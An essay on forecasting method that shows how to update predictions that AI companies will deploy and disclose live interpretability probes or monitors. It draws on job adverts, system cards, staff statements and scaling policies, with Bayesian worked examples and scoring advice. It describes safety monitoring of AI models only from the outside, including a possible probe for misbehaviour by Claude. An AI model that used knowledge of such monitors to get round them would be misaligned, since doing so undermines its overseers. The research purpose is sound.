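Each row of this illustrative table starts from a 30 per cent forecast that a company will deploy and disclose a live monitor. The odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

| Signal | Probability if deployment is coming | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability as an optional skill | 60% | 30% | 2 | 46% |
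| Duty to run probes on live traffic | 30% | 5% | 6 | 72% |
| The same duty, when such adverts also appear for unrelated reasons | 37% | 14.5% | 2.6 | 52% |

For the advert with the live-traffic duty, the new odds are 0.43 × 6 ≈ 2.57, which gives a probability of 2.57/3.57, or 72 per cent. The optional-skill advert is twice as common when deployment is coming as when it isn't, but it is weaker evidence because it is common in both cases.

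The last row allows for a 10 per cent chance that the company posts such an advert for some unrelated reason, such as copying a competitor's text or collecting applicants for later. If deployment is coming, the chance of seeing no advert is now 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 per cent, so the chance of seeing one is 37 per cent. If deployment isn't coming, the chances are 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5 per cent and 14.5 per cent. Even a few unrelated adverts weaken the signal considerably, because they nearly triple the chance of a false alarm, from 5 to 14.5 per cent.

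If no relevant advert appears, the forecast falls from 30 to 24 per cent, whether or not the unrelated adverts appear. It shouldn't fall much further, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all ran probes without officially advertising jobs that included this work.

A monitor may already be running in secret, a possibility the example leaves out. Suppose the 30 per cent consists of a 15 per cent chance that the company will deploy a monitor later and a 15 per cent chance that it already has. Suppose also that the live-traffic advert appears 20 per cent of the time before deployment, 40 per cent of the time afterwards, and 5 per cent of the time if there is no monitor and none is coming. When the advert appears, the total still rises to 72 per cent, but the chance that a monitor is already running rises from 15 to 48 per cent, while the chance of a later deployment rises only to 24 per cent.

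This second version is probably more accurate, because Anthropic's and Google's official adverts mostly mentioned probes after the companies had first used them. An advert can therefore be good evidence that a company will soon disclose something, but much weaker evidence that it is about to do something new.

The forecast for the Meta question should probably start above 30 per cent, since three competitors already run probes and two of them have published details of how to build one. The forecast for the intervention question should start lower, because Anthropic withdrew the only announced plan within days.

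### How much can one signal help?

A strong signal that rarely appears doesn't improve forecasts much on average. In the simple example, the live-traffic advert appears only 12.5 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05). One way to measure the advert's value is squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 30 per cent has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Checking for the advert reduces that to about 0.185, an improvement of 12 per cent.

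For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) to produce 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' minds about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would alter their forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, reports that the interview questions resolving in 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

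Answering even a good question may leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups whose forecasts of an AI catastrophe differed by 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. One of the best questions about the years to 2030 was expected to close only 1.2 points of that gap. A probe in production by 2028 is a much nearer outcome than extinction by 2100, so adverts may narrow disagreement more, but one advert is unlikely to resolve most of the disagreement about a company's plans.

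### Several adverts from one company

Multiplying the odds by six for each advert with the live-traffic duty is right only if the adverts are independent. Three such adverts would take the forecast from 30 to 99 per cent, but adverts from one company are seldom independent. One manager may write all three, or recruiters may reuse a template. Anthropic's two adverts for Safeguards Labs shared a phrase about steering vectors, and two of OpenAI's safety adverts shared duties word for word.

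Forecasters should weigh the second advert by how probable it was given that the first had already appeared. Suppose that probability is 90 per cent if deployment is coming and 80 per cent if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, so the second advert raises the forecast from 72 to 74 per cent, and a similar third one raises it to 76.

The same caution applies to different kinds of signal that share a cause, such as a reorganisation and a set of adverts that both follow a serious incident.

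A workable rule is to group signals by company and project, give full weight to the strongest in each group, and give the others little weight unless they add something new. Advertising the same vacancy in a second city adds almost nothing, but a second advert that names another model or another kind of harm might.

### Adverts against other evidence

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how directly they show production use.

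| Evidence | Directness | Earliness | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Very high, since it describes the served model | Usually at launch | Easy |
| Technical paper | High, if it makes the deployment clear | Late for its own company, possibly early for competitors | Easy |
| Staff statement | High, if it names the tool and the live system | Sometimes before deployment | Moderate, since many are informal and undated |
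| Job advert | Moderate with a live-traffic duty, otherwise low | Mostly after first use | Easy to read, hard to date |
| Reorganisation | Low, unless probe specialists move as a group | Unclear | Hard |
| Named tool or skill | Low by itself | Mixed | Easy to find, easy to misread |

Staff statements are the earliest signal. Google DeepMind's recruitment post for Applied Interpretability described probes that the company had not yet built, which no system card or paper did. Adverts and named tools come next, mainly because of Anthropic's early mention of steering vectors. System cards come last, and are more likely to settle the three questions than to help predict the answers.

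Other safety documents may become more useful. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic must describe its monitoring practices once its models reach a threshold for high-stakes sabotage. That description might disclose a probe for detecting misbehaviour by Claude itself, although Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows redactions.

Policies are also easier to date than adverts. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of every version of its scaling policy since September 2023, with the date each took effect. Its careers page has no such list, so outsiders have to keep their own record of adverts.

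### Existing questions and trackers

No known public forecasting question is about whether a company uses interpretability in production. The closest ones are about scientific progress, research output or revenue.

The Manifold question *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern* is about whether anyone will find something in a language model that would have been unfamiliar to AI researchers in 2006. In May 2026, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, put the chance at 26 per cent. The outcome depends on the personal judgement of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and a yes would be weak evidence about commercial use.

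Manifold's *AI honesty #3* is a market on whether interpretability tools will detect deception by 2027. Its creator did not at first clearly define "deceptive", and one trader chose not to bet for that reason. The creator later explained that a tool with almost no false alarms would count if it caught 30 per cent of deceptions but not if it caught 1 per cent. People could still disagree about whether a tool that caught 10 per cent would count.

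Revenue is closer to deployment than paper counts are. In Manifold's market on the largest annual revenue a single company will get from mechanistic interpretability in 2028, the most probable range is $10 million to $100 million, at 34 per cent. But a company could earn that money from audits rather than deployment, and the market's creator will settle it by personal estimate in 2030. Metaculus's question on how many e-prints on AI safety, interpretability or explainability will be published from 2021 through 2026 is much easier to settle. Its median forecast is about 7,000, but a paper can be published without anyone deploying its methods.

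Several people track AI companies' job adverts, but none is known to label the adverts that involve interpretability and score the resulting forecasts. Denain and Hutcheson come closest to a careful baseline. They compared the jobs open in March 2026 with those open a year earlier and looked for clues to future products, such as 15 OpenAI vacancies for a consumer device.

The blog post *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* found three interpretability jobs at Anthropic and predicted major interpretability publications and more visible honesty features in Claude within 6 to 12 months. Nobody can score that prediction because the post doesn't define "major" or "visible". The post also concluded that Anthropic was the only one of the three companies that seemed interested in how its models work. Google and OpenAI both disclosed probes in 2026, which shows that a reading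 of careers pages can miss interpretability work.

Product Hunt's *AI Hiring Radar*, a commercial tracker covering six companies, makes the stronger claim that a job posting comes before every product launch. Anthropic's adverts for people with experience of probes don't fit that claim. Another commercial tracker, gentic.news' *AI Jobs Radar* (2026), listed 2,983 jobs at 97 companies in June and counted 2,384 of them as new that month. Four-fifths of the vacancies are unlikely to have opened within a month, so "new" probably means new to the tracker.

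Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) lists 33 publicly reported moves between five companies. It doesn't cover transfers from a research team to a safeguards team within one company, which would be more informative about whether interpretability is entering production.

### How to keep a better record

The first step is to save every advert on each company's careers page once a week. Anthropic's data feed makes this easy because it includes each vacancy's number, department and full text. Anthropic added the phrase "Interpretability or probes" to its safeguards advert at some point in a 68-day period in early 2026. Weekly copies would have narrowed that to seven days and probably shown whether the phrase came before or after the probes for Opus 4.6. The tracker should also save staff recruitment posts and vendors' adverts, and keep following companies that change websites,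 as Google DeepMind did in April.

The coding rules should be public before the first copy is made. Two people who don't know the deployment dates can then apply them. If they change a rule later, they should recode all the old copies, or an apparent change in hiring may only reflect the new rule.

Forecasters should also compare each interpretability advert with an ordinary one from the same company, such as an advert for a database engineer. If Anthropic rewrites both in the same week, it has probably refreshed its careers page. The comparison should leave out sales jobs, because Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related work grew from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's vacancies in a year. The share of all other vacancies fell from 83 to 69 per cent, so an interpretability team that kept a constant share of those vacancies would have seen its share of the total fall by about a sixth.

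To estimate the false-alarm rate, which was 5 per cent in the worked example, the tracker has to include companies that post live-traffic adverts and then disclose nothing. A comparison group within one company cannot provide this rate.

Every month, forecasters should record two probabilities for each question, one based only on published documents and one that also uses adverts and team changes. If the second set hasn't scored better than the first by the end of 2028, the adverts weren't worth collecting.

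The score should reward forecasters for being right early, for example by averaging the squared error over every day until the question settles. Suppose it settles on day 200, when a company discloses a monitor. A forecaster who moved from 30 to 70 per cent on day 100 has an average error of 0.29, while one who did so on day 180 has 0.45. If only their final forecasts counted, both would score 0.09.

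The tracker should also have a column for lead time, which is the deployment date minus the signal date. For Anthropic's phrase about probes, lead time would be between −107 and −39 days, measured against the shadow deployment. Its phrase about steering vectors would have no figure, because no deployment has been confirmed. The tracker should count a signal as a false alarm if no deployment is disclosed within a year, and a deployment with no earlier signal as a miss.

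Two years of records will still contain few events. If two out of four live-traffic adverts came before a deployment, the success rate would be 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 7 to 93 per cent. Counting each newly monitored model or type of harm as a separate event would give more data, but events at the same company, like its adverts, would not be independent of each other.
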